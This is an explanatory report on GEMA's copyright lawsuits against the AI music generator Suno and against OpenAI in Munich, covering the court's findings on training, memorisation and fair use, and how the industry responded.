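# GEMA's lawsuits and licences for AI developers after the Suno ruling

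## GEMA, Suno and the copyright rules at issue

GEMA is the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It offers AI companies a paid licence for its members' music. It has also sued two American AI companies in Munich and won both cases at first instance. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that appeared in the output of its chatbot ChatGPT (the OpenAI judgment). On 31 July 2026, the same chamber ruled against Suno, whose software generates finished songs, over six musical compositions (the Suno judgment). Neither judgment is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. Suno said on the day it lost that it was considering an appeal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by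 GEMA in Germany*.

### What GEMA licenses, and for whom

A collecting society licenses many authors' works together and passes the fees on to them. This saves a songwriter from bargaining with every bar and radio station that plays a song, but it also limits the songwriter's control over where it is played. Campus Darstellende Künste's *Collecting societies* gives the example of a director who wants background music on stage by a composer who belongs to GEMA. GEMA grants the permission and ensures that the composer is paid, but the composer can no longer decide where others perform the piece.

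GEMA describes itself as a trustee for more than 100,000 members, who are composers, lyricists, publishers and their legal successors. It also acts for over two million rights holders worldwide. According to GEMA's *This is our setup*, it does this through agreements with collecting societies in other countries. Its repertoire is all the works whose rights it manages.

In 2025, GEMA took in €1.34 billion and paid out €1.15 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Germany’s GEMA paid out $1.3B to rightsholders in 2025, up 1.4% YoY*. Live and background music brought in €530 million, online music €328 million, and radio and television €293 million. In its transparency report for that year, GEMA rated AI-generated music a "high risk" to its revenues and its win against OpenAI a "high opportunity" for new revenues.

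GEMA's rights cover the composition and lyrics but not the recording. GEMA explains that performers and record producers have separate rights in the recording, known as neighbouring rights, which another German society, GVL, manages. The public knows "Daddy Cool" from the group Boney M., for example, but GEMA credits the music to Frank Farian and the lyrics to George Reyam, and enforces those writers' rights. It can still object to a sound file because, as it argues in *Fragen und Antworten zu den KI-Klagen gegen Suno AI und Open AI* (2025), anyone who plays a recording also plays the composition and lyrics in it. GEMA pointed out that Suno's voices resembled those of the famous singers, but only as evidence that Suno had trained on the originals. The distinction between composition and recording also matters for the deals Suno has since made with record companies, because permission to use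 a recording does not by itself cover the composition.

Members transfer their rights to GEMA through a standard contract. In 2022 their general assembly amended it so that GEMA could object on their behalf to automated analysis of their works. GEMA concedes that generative AI was less important then. For the Suno case, according to the published judgment of the regional court (*Landgericht*, LG), LG München I (2026), writers, publishers and representatives of two dead songwriters signed supplementary agreements that expressly name AI training and AI output. They signed these between September 2024 and October 2025. GEMA maintains that the standard contract already covered both uses, but it apparently preferred not to rely on that.

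GEMA offers a two-part licence to AI companies that generate music. It also offers PLAI by GEMA, a licensed dataset for training tools that do not generate music, such as software that transcribes a recording into notes.

### Suno's product and business

Suno was founded in 2022 and is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to a company profile by Tianshi (2026) for the investment research site Contrary Research. Users of its music generator type a prompt that can contain lyrics or a description of the song, a musical style and a title. They can also upload a sample recording or choose the gender of the singing voice. Within seconds, Suno returns two recordings to play, share or download. To get a version of "Forever Young", GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, the title and the style "80s, Synth pop, male voices", with no instructions about melody or harmony.

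According to the judgment, anyone who registers with Suno can make 10 songs a day for free for non-commercial use. Subscriptions cost $10 a month for 500 songs, or 2 cents a song, and $30 a month for 2,000 songs, or 1.5 cents a song. Both subscriptions allow commercial use.

By May 2024 more than 10 million people had used Suno. In February 2026 its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said that number had passed 100 million, with 2 million paid subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno* reported. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income projected over a year, so these figures imply about $12.50 a month per subscriber. The $300 million is not far below the roughly $370 million GEMA collected from all online music in 2025. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) still gave the February figures in September.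 Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025 and at $5.4 billion in June 2026, when it raised more than $400 million, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

The lawsuit concerns versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator. On 9 September, *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) announced a new generation of models and the retirement of all earlier ones. Chief product officer Jack Brody said Suno had trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG, and Believe*). Suno says the user data shows which of two recordings people preferred and does not include the audio they upload. It named Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe as its partners for v6, but not GEMA.

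### How Suno trained its generator

The court described the training in its account of the facts, before it turned to the claims on which the parties disagree.

Suno first built a collection of millions of complete recordings, because a model trained on excerpts cannot learn how a musical form unfolds over several minutes. It took the six songs in the case from YouTube by stream-ripping, or saving a stream as a permanent file. YouTube tries to prevent this with a "rolling cipher", a frequently changing calculation that hides the audio file's address, but Suno got around it. The company then converted the files and made spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. It sorted the material into datasets for training, validation and testing, and kept backups. Suno had therefore made several copies of each song before training began.

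Suno then collected metadata, such as titles, genres and lyrics, from freely accessible websites and joined it to the audio files in what the court calls bundles. Because of this link, a prompt such as "Schlager" or a line of lyrics can later call up the sounds that were paired with it in training.

Suno then cut the bundles into tokens, small units made up only of numbers. An audio token covers a slice of 10 to 50 milliseconds, so a three-minute song yields between 3,600 and 18,000 slices. The token encodes properties of its slice, such as loudness, timbre and whether a voice is present, and the process deliberately discards some detail. Suno then turned the tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that also capture how close tokens are to each other in meaning.

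The model started as a set of random parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Suno used the vectors to adjust these parameters over many training cycles and billions of calculations. The finished model contains no audio files as such, and the main technical dispute in the case is over what it does contain.

Two kinds of neural network make up the generator. One is a transformer, the design behind chatbots, which calculates what token is likely to come next. It gives every possible token a score, and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

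p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n))

Here z(i) is the score of token i and n is the number of possible tokens. With three possible tokens, scored 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The same input always gives the same probabilities. If the software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, one prompt can lead to different songs.

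The other network is a diffusion model. Suno trained it to recognise noise by feeding it recordings with artificially added noise. In use, the model estimates how much of a signal is noise and subtracts part of that estimate, which leaves a slightly cleaner signal. It repeats this for as long as it detects relevant noise.

Suno trained its model in the United States, but an outside provider keeps a copy on servers in Germany so that users there get songs without delay. The case therefore involves conduct in two countries, under two sets of copyright rules.

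### The rules and what they mean for music

The **reproduction right**, in section 16 of the German Copyright Act, is the author's exclusive right to make copies. A company that presses "Daddy Cool" on vinyl needs permission to copy the composition as well as the recording. The right also covers digital copies, and GEMA argues that it applies to both the files Suno used for training and whatever remains of the songs in the model.

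**Communication to the public**, in section 15(2) of the same Act, is the author's exclusive right to bring a work to an audience without physical copies. A streaming service that offers "Forever Young" communicates the song to the public, even if no listener keeps a file. GEMA points out that streaming services pay for licences and argues that a generator whose output is nearly the same song should pay too.

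**Memorisation** means that particular training works are fixed in a model's parameters, so that the model can reproduce them. **Regurgitation** means that all or part of a training work appears in the output. A model has memorised "Atemlos durch die Nacht" if its parameters hold enough of the song to reproduce the melody, and it regurgitates the song when a user hears that melody in the output. An output filter could prevent regurgitation without affecting memorisation, which is why GEMA challenges them separately.

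The **text and data mining exception** in section 44b of the Act comes from EU law. It allows people to copy works they have lawfully accessed in order to analyse them automatically. For example, a musicologist could copy thousands of songs to measure how the tempo of pop music has changed. Lawyers disagree about whether the exception also covers training a model that makes new songs.

Rights holders can exclude their works from the exception with a **reservation of rights**, and GEMA published one for its repertoire in the legal notice on its website. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. GEMA argues that its reservation makes the training unlawful even if the exception would otherwise apply.

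**Fair use** is the American rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Courts decide whether a use qualifies by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market. A parody that borrows the opening line of a well-known song may qualify. GEMA describes fair use as permitting uses that do not significantly harm rights holders. This description mostly reflects the fourth factor and leaves out arguments that AI companies make under the first. Because Suno trained in the United States, the Munich judges had to apply the American rule. They spent 30 pages explaining it, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter.

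### Timeline

GEMA had its licence terms ready in September 2024, two months before it sued OpenAI. It then extended its legal action to playable music, which its announcement *Fair remuneration demanded* calls GEMA's "core area". The announcement also named Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady", which is not one of the six songs in the judgment. Those six are "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

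Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in the United States in June 2024, before GEMA did, and other rights holders have followed. The table combines those cases with the Munich dates, which two law firms document. CMS's *Germany* (2026) covers the Suno case and listed the ruling against Suno as not yet final. HÄRTING (2026) gives the date and number of the OpenAI judgment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
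| September 2024 | GEMA presents its two-part licence for generative AI |
| November 2024 | GEMA sues OpenAI in Munich |
| 17 January 2025 | GEMA's lawyers send Suno a formal warning letter |
| 21 January 2025 | GEMA sues Suno in Munich |
| 11 November 2025 | The court rules largely for GEMA against OpenAI (case 42 O 14139/24); OpenAI later appeals |
| November 2025 | Warner settles with Suno and agrees to license music to it; the Danish collecting society Koda sues Suno in Copenhagen |
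| 9 March 2026 | The Munich court hears the Suno case |
| 31 July 2026 | The court rules largely for GEMA against Suno (case 42 O 763/25) |
| 17 August 2026 | The music publisher Round Hill sues Suno, seeking damages that it says could reach or exceed $1 billion |
| 2 September 2026 | The Canadian collecting society SOCAN files a claim against Suno in Canada's Federal Court |
| 9 September 2026 | Suno launches v6 and begins retiring its earlier models |

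## Why GEMA sues: its case and its supporters

GEMA wants AI companies to pay its members, both for training on their music and for the songs the trained models produce. In January 2025 it described its two lawsuits as test cases meant to establish its licence on the market. It does not want to ban generative AI. Its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, has said the aim is to negotiate as equals, not "to clear Suno from the face of the earth", according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026).

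### The argument for a continuing share

A music generator can produce melody and harmony only after a company has trained it on recordings of music that people wrote. GEMA calls these works the "raw materials" of the business and complains that AI companies took them from the internet without asking or paying. On this view, AI companies should pay songwriters as they would any other supplier.

GEMA also argues that Suno competes with the songwriters whose work it relies on. Holzmüller told DW that people make about 7 million songs a day with Suno and that about 75,000 of them end up on streaming services. That is only about 1 per cent, but more than 27 million songs a year. He also worries about music for films and social media, which until recently gave many songwriters a living. Someone who needs background music for a video may care mostly about mood and price, and Suno's subscribers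 pay 2 cents a song or less. A composer can therefore lose work to Suno even if it copies nothing she wrote.

GEMA concludes that a single payment for training would not be enough, because the model keeps generating revenue from the works and the authors should keep receiving a share. Holzmüller wants to "put a price tag on the output", ideally one that makes AI music as expensive as human music. He believes people would then still choose human music. A fee on the generator alone is unlikely to raise the price that much, since a song would cost only 3 or 4 cents even if Suno doubled its prices. But GEMA also wants to license later uses of a song, for example in a film, which could narrow the price gap further.

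AI companies reply that human musicians also learn from the songs they hear, and nobody charges them for it. Holzmüller calls the comparison "completely ridiculous", because no human can take in millions of recordings. This difference in scale is a good reason for lawmakers to treat machines differently from people, but it does not prove that the machine copies, and copyright protects particular works rather than styles.

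GEMA's economic argument is broader than its evidence in court. Cheap background music can hurt composers even if it resembles none of their songs, but GEMA won in Munich with outputs that closely resembled six songs. Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, told DW that tests like GEMA's connect the use of works in training with the harm that output does in the market. That connection is clear for the six songs, but weaker for the millions of daily outputs that don't resemble any particular song.

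In November 2024, GEMA published an AI Charter of ten ethical and legal principles, which set out its wider demands. In GEMA's announcement, the chairman of its supervisory board, Ralf Weigand, complained that every few years a new business worth billions uses creators' works without giving them a share. The charter calls on AI companies to ask permission, disclose which works they trained on and share their revenues, according to Complete Music Update's *GEMA publishes AI Charter* (2024). It also says that providers must not shift responsibility to their users, as Suno later tried to do in court by arguing that GEMA was responsible for the output because it had typed the prompts.

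In its charter, GEMA also argues for collective negotiations through collecting societies. A few companies own most of the computing power and money in AI, so a songwriter bargaining alone would be in a weak position even with the law on her side. Senftleben makes the related point that a songwriter does not have to be famous to join GEMA, so its licences could bring money to far more people.

In the charter, GEMA declares that creators alone decide how others use their works, but under a collective licence GEMA makes many of those decisions. A songwriter who wants to keep her music out of AI altogether has a different aim from a society that wants to license it.

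### The Goldmedia forecast and GEMA's revenues since

GEMA's study *AI and Music* (2024), by the consultancy Goldmedia, forecast that AI would put €950 million of royalties at risk in Germany and France by 2028. That is about 71 per cent of GEMA's total revenue in 2025, although the forecast also covers France.

GEMA's accounts do not show a loss on that scale so far. Music Business Worldwide reported that its total revenue rose by 0.4 per cent in 2025. German inflation was 2.2 per cent, so revenue shrank in real terms. Online music grew by 5.7 per cent and live and background music by 5.6 per cent, while radio and television fell by 5 per cent. Income from reproduction rights fell by 42 per cent, to €26 million, but GEMA attributed this to restructured contracts and the decline of physical formats.

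The accounts don't support the forecast, but they don't refute it either, since 2028 has not arrived and they cannot show how much GEMA would have collected without AI. Suno's subscription income is better evidence that people will pay for AI music. But many of its subscribers would never have hired a composer or licensed a song, so only an unknown part of that income is money that songwriters have lost.

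### Why GEMA needs lawsuits to sell a licence

In January 2025 GEMA admitted that its licence had not yet caught on. It accused many AI companies of citing unsettled legal questions to keep using music for free as long as possible. According to GEMA, Suno did not respond to repeated requests to license the works.

From the company's side, this may be perfectly rational. If money is all that matters, a licence is worth buying only when

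fee < chance of losing in court × cost of losing

Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence costs an AI company €10 million and a defeat would cost it €50 million. The company should pay for the licence only if it thinks it has more than a 20 per cent chance of losing. A judgment for GEMA raises that chance for every other company in the same position, including those GEMA has never sued. The court also sets the cost of losing, through damages and orders to stop using the works.

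This is why GEMA could rate AI music as a risk and the OpenAI judgment as an opportunity. Holzmüller said the judgment helped build "the foundations of a sustainable licensing market", according to Music Business Worldwide. Complete Music Update wrote that the prospect of more litigation in Europe might push Suno towards more licensing deals.

A company could also lower its risk by moving to a country with weaker copyright protection. GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, welcomed GEMA's ability to sue in Munich over training in the United States, but said it also needs European lawmakers to help stop AI companies from relocating to countries that do not respect copyright. GEMA did not specify in its statement on the ruling what law it wants.

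### How GEMA built its test cases

GEMA began with lyrics, where copying is easy to show by comparing two texts. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of GEMA members' songs without searching the internet, and GEMA concluded that OpenAI must have trained it on them. GEMA needed separate consent from the authors and publishers in the case, because the right to display lyrics as text is distinct from the right to perform a song.

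The music was harder to assess because the judges had to compare melody, harmony and rhythm, and both sides hired experts. At the hearing on 9 March 2026, the court played all the originals and all the disputed outputs aloud. Suno also argued that the six compositions were too unoriginal for copyright to protect. Against this, LG München I cited Suno's own expert, who had found creative elements in five of the six.

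The remaining song, "Rasputin", was a harder case for GEMA because part of its verse clearly resembles a Turkish folk song. The court still protected it because the writers had combined the verse with a new chorus. With "Mambo No. 5", GEMA avoided a similar problem by suing only over the chorus that Lou Bega and his co-writer had added to Pérez Prado's older piece.

GEMA's staff and lawyers had put the original lyrics into their prompts, so the words in the output were not evidence against Suno, and GEMA based its claim only on the music. They entered 338 prompts: 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 12 for "Forever Young", 8 for "Rasputin" and 4 for "Mambo No. 5". For each song, GEMA submitted the output with the most striking similarity, but it maintains that the others also infringed its rights. Recordings selected this way show what Suno's generator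 can produce, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so.

GEMA expanded its case in October 2025, nine months after suing, by also asking the court to prohibit the copying for training. Suno objected to the late addition, but the judges allowed it, partly because the arguments about how the model works and whether GEMA may sue mattered to both the old claims and the new one.

GEMA limited its case to six works to keep the evidence manageable, Complete Music Update explained. In GEMA's view, the court's reasoning applies to any GEMA work in Suno's training data, so Suno now needs a licence for the whole repertoire. That is probably right about the copies Suno made for training, if the judgment survives an appeal. It is less certain for the copies inside the model. Hits exist online in many versions, so they probably appear more often in a model's training data than an obscure album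 track does, and the model is more likely to have memorised them. Welp said that Suno's system stores "significant quantities" of nearly complete works and that recent research suggests this is "just the tip of the iceberg", but six famous songs cannot establish that on their own.

### Suno's challenge to GEMA's right to sue

Suno also argued that GEMA was the wrong plaintiff. GEMA relied on its supplementary agreements with the authors, which made its AI rights exclusive and allowed it to pursue past infringements. Only the agreement for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" was complete when GEMA sued. For the other five songs, at least one signature came later, and the last signature for "Mambo No. 5" came in October 2025.

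Suno called the agreements unfair standard terms and pointed out that some authors had signed different versions. The court rejected both objections because the authors had signed specifically so that GEMA could pursue this case, and so knew which rights they were transferring, and because the differences between versions did not affect the transfer.

Suno made three further objections:

| Suno's objection | The court's answer |
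|---|---|
| International Copyright Enterprise (ICE), which licenses the online repertoire of GEMA, Britain's PRS for Music and Sweden's STIM across Europe, holds the online rights. | ICE acts in the societies' name. They have not assigned their rights to it. |
| The Harry Fox Agency, an American licensing agency that has a reciprocal agreement with GEMA, holds the rights for the United States. | This was speculation. GEMA had explained that the agency only passes on licence offers, which rights holders can accept. |
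| One of the three authors of "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" never signed. | Each co-author can demand on his own that an infringer stop, and can authorise GEMA to make that demand for him. |

The third objection was the most serious. The court agreed with Suno that two co-authors cannot transfer exclusive rights in a song that belongs to three. It therefore read the agreements as permission for GEMA to seek an injunction on behalf of the two who had signed, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd. Shortly before the hearing, they also gave GEMA an express authorisation in case the agreements were not enough. The court found that American law also allows co-authors to sue separately. But GEMA sought damages only for the other four songs, presumably because of the missing signature.

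"Daddy Cool" shows how much work a single song can take in court. Suno disputed that Frank Farian had composed the music alone. Farian had died, so the court heard one of his long-standing advisers, who had been a child when Farian wrote the song. It then had to interpret a power of attorney he had drawn up before a heart operation to decide whether the adviser and Farian's daughter could sign for him.

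LG München I based GEMA's right to sue over these six songs on the special agreements and refused Suno's request that GEMA produce its standard contracts with the authors. GEMA has no special agreement for most of its repertoire, so another AI company could still argue that the standard contract does not cover AI. GEMA would have to win that point separately.

### How the music industry received the ruling

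Holzmüller called 31 July a good day for authors and said that the court had recognised Suno's activities as "theft of intellectual property", according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*. Theft is his word for what the court treated as copyright infringement. GEMA also announced that AI companies need its licences even under American copyright law, a claim that goes further than the judgment. The court rejected Suno's fair use defence in view of outputs that closely resembled the originals, so a company whose model produces no such outputs could still argue that its training was fair use.

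Songwriters abroad welcomed the result. Tom Gray, chair of the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters and composers in Britain and Ireland, thanked GEMA for spending its money on the case. He urged other collecting societies to take note instead of waiting for American courts to set "flawed precedents". They may not all be able to follow GEMA's example, because music publishers probably control the relevant rights in British and American songs, according to Complete Music Update, while the societies control them in much of the rest of Europe.

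In Denmark, Jens Skov Thomsen said it was important that the court had rejected fair use for a commercial service that reproduces recognisable parts of artists' works, according to Artisten's *Historic ruling against Suno for illegal use of music*.

Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that the singers Peter Maffay, Karo Schrader and Balbina came to Munich to hear the verdict. Maffay called it a very important day, but he is active in GEMA, and musicians who travel to hear a verdict are not a fair sample of the profession. The signature of the third author of "Forever Young" is missing, but the judgment gives no reason for this, so it does not show that the author dissented.

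The German music press was more cautious than GEMA. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de, called the ruling an important interim victory but warned against declaring a revolution in copyright while the judgment could still be appealed.

### Koda's case against Suno in Denmark

The Danish collecting society Koda sued Suno at Copenhagen City Court on 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment. It accused Suno of "the biggest theft in music history", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again*. Koda (2025) announced that the songs in its case include Aqua's "Barbie Girl", MØ's "Final Song" and Laid Back's "Sunshine Reggae". Its chief executive, Gorm Arildsen, said that Koda was excited about responsible AI but wanted consent, transparency and payment. GEMA demands largely the same things in its charter.

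The case has since moved to Denmark's Eastern High Court, and on 3 December 2026 PRS for Music announced that it was joining as an intervener, a third party that supports one side. PRS has about 190,000 members and is adding evidence about songs such as Oasis's "Wonderwall" and Coldplay's "Fix You", according to B.T.'s *Oasis og Coldplay bliver del af dansk AI-søgsmål mod musiktjeneste* (2026). Koda and PRS say that a musicologist compared a-ha's "Take On Me" with a Suno track and found that the track was beyond doubt a cover version, according to Boles's *PRS for Music joins Koda's Suno lawsuit in Denmark* (2026). The Danish judges still have to assess that evidence. The Munich judgment does not bind them, although copyright law in both countries rests on the same EU directives.

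The Canadian society SOCAN has brought a broader case than GEMA's. It alleges that Suno infringed the copyright in at least 150 songs, according to B.T.'s *Endnu en musikorganisation sagsøger AI-selskab for at stjæle sange* (2026). If SOCAN can prove its claims, they would be better evidence of how much music Suno's models can reproduce than the six hits in GEMA's case. But the longer list of songs also gives Suno many more chances to dispute who owns the rights.

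## How Suno and OpenAI defend unlicensed training

Suno and OpenAI argue that a model learns from songs much as a musician does, and that nobody needs a licence to learn. They rely on the basic copyright rule that authors own the particular form they give a work, but not the facts, styles and techniques that other people pick up from it.

LG München I applied the same rule to music. Copyright can protect a melody, or a particular combination of rhythm, harmony and arrangement, but not the rules of harmony, familiar rhythms or the simplest sequences of notes, which anyone may use.

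### Learning patterns and copying songs

Suno told LG München I that its model's parameters express only patterns and general features learned from the training data, and that the model does not contain the recordings themselves. It says the model learns in the same way as a human listener. Anyone who listens to enough disco notices that many songs have about the same tempo as "Daddy Cool" (128 beats a minute) and "Rasputin" (126), both in four-four time, and can use that knowledge in a new song for free.

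Suno added that turning a recording into tokens discards too much detail for anyone to rebuild a passage exactly. It said the generator samples from probabilities to produce variety rather than replicas, and that the parameters can't hold even 1 per cent of the training data.

The court accepted part of this argument. It agreed that anyone may use the uncreative information in a work, that automated analysis does not in itself infringe copyright, and that the statistical relationships a model learns are this kind of information. But it found that Suno's model had absorbed the six songs themselves as well as information about them.

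Suno explained the outputs by telling the court that its training data can contain several versions of one song. The model then learns a stronger link between the song's title or lyrics and its key, rhythm and other features, so a user who enters those rare words gets music with mostly similar features. Suno calls this a statistical relationship. That argument is strong when the model learns a pattern from many songs, such as the general features of disco, but much weaker when the pattern comes from ten versions of "Forever Young" and describes that one song.

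The comparison with a musician is limited in a similar way. A pianist can learn "Atemlos durch die Nacht" by heart without a licence, but the bar where she plays it needs one. Nobody treats her memory as a copy, but unlike a model, it can't be duplicated and put on servers in another country.

### Why the companies object to a licence requirement

A person can learn from a song just by listening, but Suno had to copy millions of complete recordings to train its model. It told LG München I that it copied them only to extract information about style, structure and musical relationships. If that copying needs a licence, rights holders can in effect charge for information that copyright does not protect.

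AI companies would also have to find and pay the rights holders, which can be complicated even for one song. In GEMA's own evidence, the three agreements for "Mambo No. 5" differ on how to share the money: one follows GEMA's distribution plan, one gives each party a third, and one has no rule. A collecting society does much of this work for an AI company, but not for the recordings. Suno's licensed v6 suggests that a company worth billions can find and pay rights holders, but it doesn't show that a new company could.

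Suno also disputed that unpaid licence fees count as harm to GEMA's members. This argument has some logic, because a company owes a fee only if it needed permission, and the parties disagree about whether Suno did.

Suno based its boldest argument on the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Suno argued that these duties make sense only if companies may sell models in Europe without licences for everything they trained on, so a company that publishes the summary has done all that copyright requires. The court replied that the summary is meant to help rights holders enforce their rights, which they could hardly do if publishing it ended those rights. It also quoted the EU's code of practice for these providers, under which following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law.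 Suno is probably right that European lawmakers expected some training without licences, but this does not mean they allowed all of it.

The companies have a better argument based on the ruling's consequences. The court held that the text and data mining exception can cover copies made to prepare training, but not works that the model memorises. It added that if developers cannot yet prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. A developer may not know in advance which songs a model will memorise, so to be safe it would have to license all of them, including the great majority from which the model may learn only general patterns.

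Suno objected that this was an unjustified restriction under constitutional law, but the court disagreed. It refused to extend the exception because AI companies alone create the risk of memorisation, and authors would otherwise bear that risk without payment. This allocates the risk reasonably, but it makes lawful learning more expensive.

### The public benefit that Suno claims

Suno told the court that the public benefit of its generator outweighs any effect on the market for music. In its statement of 31 July 2026, reported by Music Business Worldwide, Suno said its core belief is that everyone should have the chance to enjoy making music, and that its users include top artists, songwriters and ordinary fans.

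GEMA's own figures partly support this, since they suggest that few of the songs people make with Suno reach streaming services. Some of the songs that don't may still replace a composer's work, but many probably please the people who made them without taking a job from any songwriter.

However, people could get the same pleasure from a generator trained on licensed music. To defend unlicensed training, Suno would need to show what users lose when it pays for songs, such as a low price or a better model. That is harder now that Suno sells v6, a licensed model, as an improvement.

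### What the companies say about the rulings

Suno also said in its statement that it had trained its models "to create new songs, not reproduce existing ones". It accused the court of a "fundamental mischaracterization" of how its technology works, how people use it and how American law applies.

Suno's complaint about the technology is hard to reconcile with the court's reasoning, because LG München I wrote that it did not regard the model as a large database or the outputs as exact copies. Suno may have a better complaint about the evidence, since the judges refused its request for a court-appointed expert to examine whether the six songs were in the model. They found that Suno had not dealt adequately with the studies GEMA submitted and had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

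Suno argued that users do not normally enter the complete lyrics of existing songs. GEMA replied that many posts in forums and on social media show them doing so. Suno also accused GEMA of provoking the similarities with thousands of elaborate prompts. The court called this accusation simply false. Most of GEMA's 3,779 prompts had nothing to do with the six songs, and the rest repeated one prompt per song.

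On American law, Suno relies on fair use and on earlier rulings about training by Anthropic and Meta.

OpenAI had used similar arguments to defend ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics, according to HÄRTING, and lost before the same court. Henneberg (2026), in *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)*, lists four other defences that failed:

- The right to quote did not apply, because a model does not engage with the ideas in a work it reproduces.
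- The exception for pastiche, or artistic imitation, requires an artistic personality, which a model lacks.
- The exception for private copying is for people, and OpenAI is a company.
- The exception for scientific research did not apply because too much of OpenAI's profit goes to investors.

A developer using these defences accepts that there is a copy but argues that a rule permits it, whereas a developer using the learning argument denies that there is a copy.

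OpenAI won on one point. The court dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT violated authors' personality rights by attributing altered versions of their lyrics to them, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025).

### Suno's safeguards

Suno told LG München I that it had taken several precautions against copying. It said that a filter reliably stops users from entering protected lyrics word for word. Suno also restricts artists' names, producer tags (short audio signatures that some producers put in their tracks) and uploads of recordings. Rights holders can ask it to remove outputs they believe infringe their rights. Its terms of use forbid users to enter protected material or generate songs that could infringe someone's rights.

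GEMA replied that these measures were not in place when it sued in January 2025. This is plausible for the lyrics filter, because GEMA's test prompts contained the complete original lyrics and were not blocked. GEMA also argued that the measures can only stop the model from outputting memorised songs and do not remove those songs from it.

Some of the measures have obvious gaps even against regurgitation. Roh and colleagues (2025), whose research the court cited, replaced lyrics with nonsense that kept their sound, rhyme and cadence, and Suno's model still produced music very close to the originals. A filter that looks for exact wording would miss such prompts. Rights holders have to find a song before they can get it removed, but an unpublished output is accessible only through its direct link.

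The safeguards support Suno's claim that it does not aim to sell copies. Suno also told the court that it had not known of any memorisation in its model. GEMA answered that Suno should have known since 2021, when Carlini and colleagues published a study showing that language models can reproduce their training data.

### The argument that the six songs are not original

Suno claims that none of the six songs deserves copyright protection, which extends the argument about patterns to the songs themselves. If "Atemlos durch die Nacht" is only a collection of familiar patterns, a model that reproduces it has not copied anything that anyone owns.

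EU law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation and to reflect free creative choices, but an original arrangement of familiar elements is enough. LG München I decided whether this test was met without appointing an expert, because the standard is the view of people reasonably familiar with music and open to it, and the judges counted themselves among them.

For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", Suno pointed to the 1899 piece "My Polly", Rosanne Cash's "Land of Dreams" and Noah Cyrus's "Punches". The judges found the rise to the highest note much less dramatic in all three. They noted that the verse of "Atemlos" has six bars, which is unusual in Schlager, and that from the pre-chorus on every phrase ends on a minor chord where listeners would expect the home chord. Suno compared "Forever Young" to Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World", but the court saw no similarity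 relevant to copyright.

Suno's own expert undermined the defence, but the expert's report could still have supported a more modest argument: that copyright protects only limited parts of the songs, leaving others freer to use the rest. The expert rated the originality of several melodies as low, and found some of the creativity in details such as the string riffs in "Daddy Cool" and the synthesised trumpet at the end of "Forever Young". Suno did argue that the outputs contained no recognisable protected elements, but the court found that they did, according to King (2026).

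### The reported motion against the presiding judge

The court had planned to hear the case on 26 January 2026. A week before that date, *GEMA, Suno copyright hearing in Munich court postponed* (Westphal and Preiss, 2026) reported that the court had moved the hearing to 9 March.

Henneberg attributes the delay to Suno. He says the company asked for the removal of the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, who had also ruled against OpenAI. The court refused, but Suno could still appeal, so the hearing could not go ahead as planned. Henneberg cites a Bavarian justice ministry press release dated 20 January. The published judgment does not mention the motion in its account of the proceedings, so the claim rests on his report alone.

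Henneberg, a lawyer and computer scientist who makes music with Suno, concludes that the company sought a different judge because it could not change the OpenAI judgment. This is his guess at Suno's motive, and he openly sympathises with the Munich court's approach.

### Independent doubts about the Munich approach

LG München I acknowledged that legal scholars disagree about whether a model can contain a copy of a work and whether the text and data mining exception would permit such a copy. It said they disagree partly because they assume different technical facts.

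The court also named a commentary on German copyright law, edited by Dreier and Schulze, that disagrees with its holding that a model can contain a copy even if only someone with special knowledge and full access to the parameters could make the work perceptible. The disagreement would matter for a song that a model has stored but ordinary prompts never reproduce. The commentary's view would not have helped Suno, because the court found that an average user could call up the six songs.

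Judges elsewhere have been more receptive to AI companies. According to The Freelance, a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI directly contradicts the Munich finding that the model copies the works. US courts found that Anthropic's and Meta's training was fair use, but largely because users did not receive the original works in the output, as King explains. Those rulings support the idea that training can be lawful learning, but they help Suno less with outputs that closely resemble "Forever Young".

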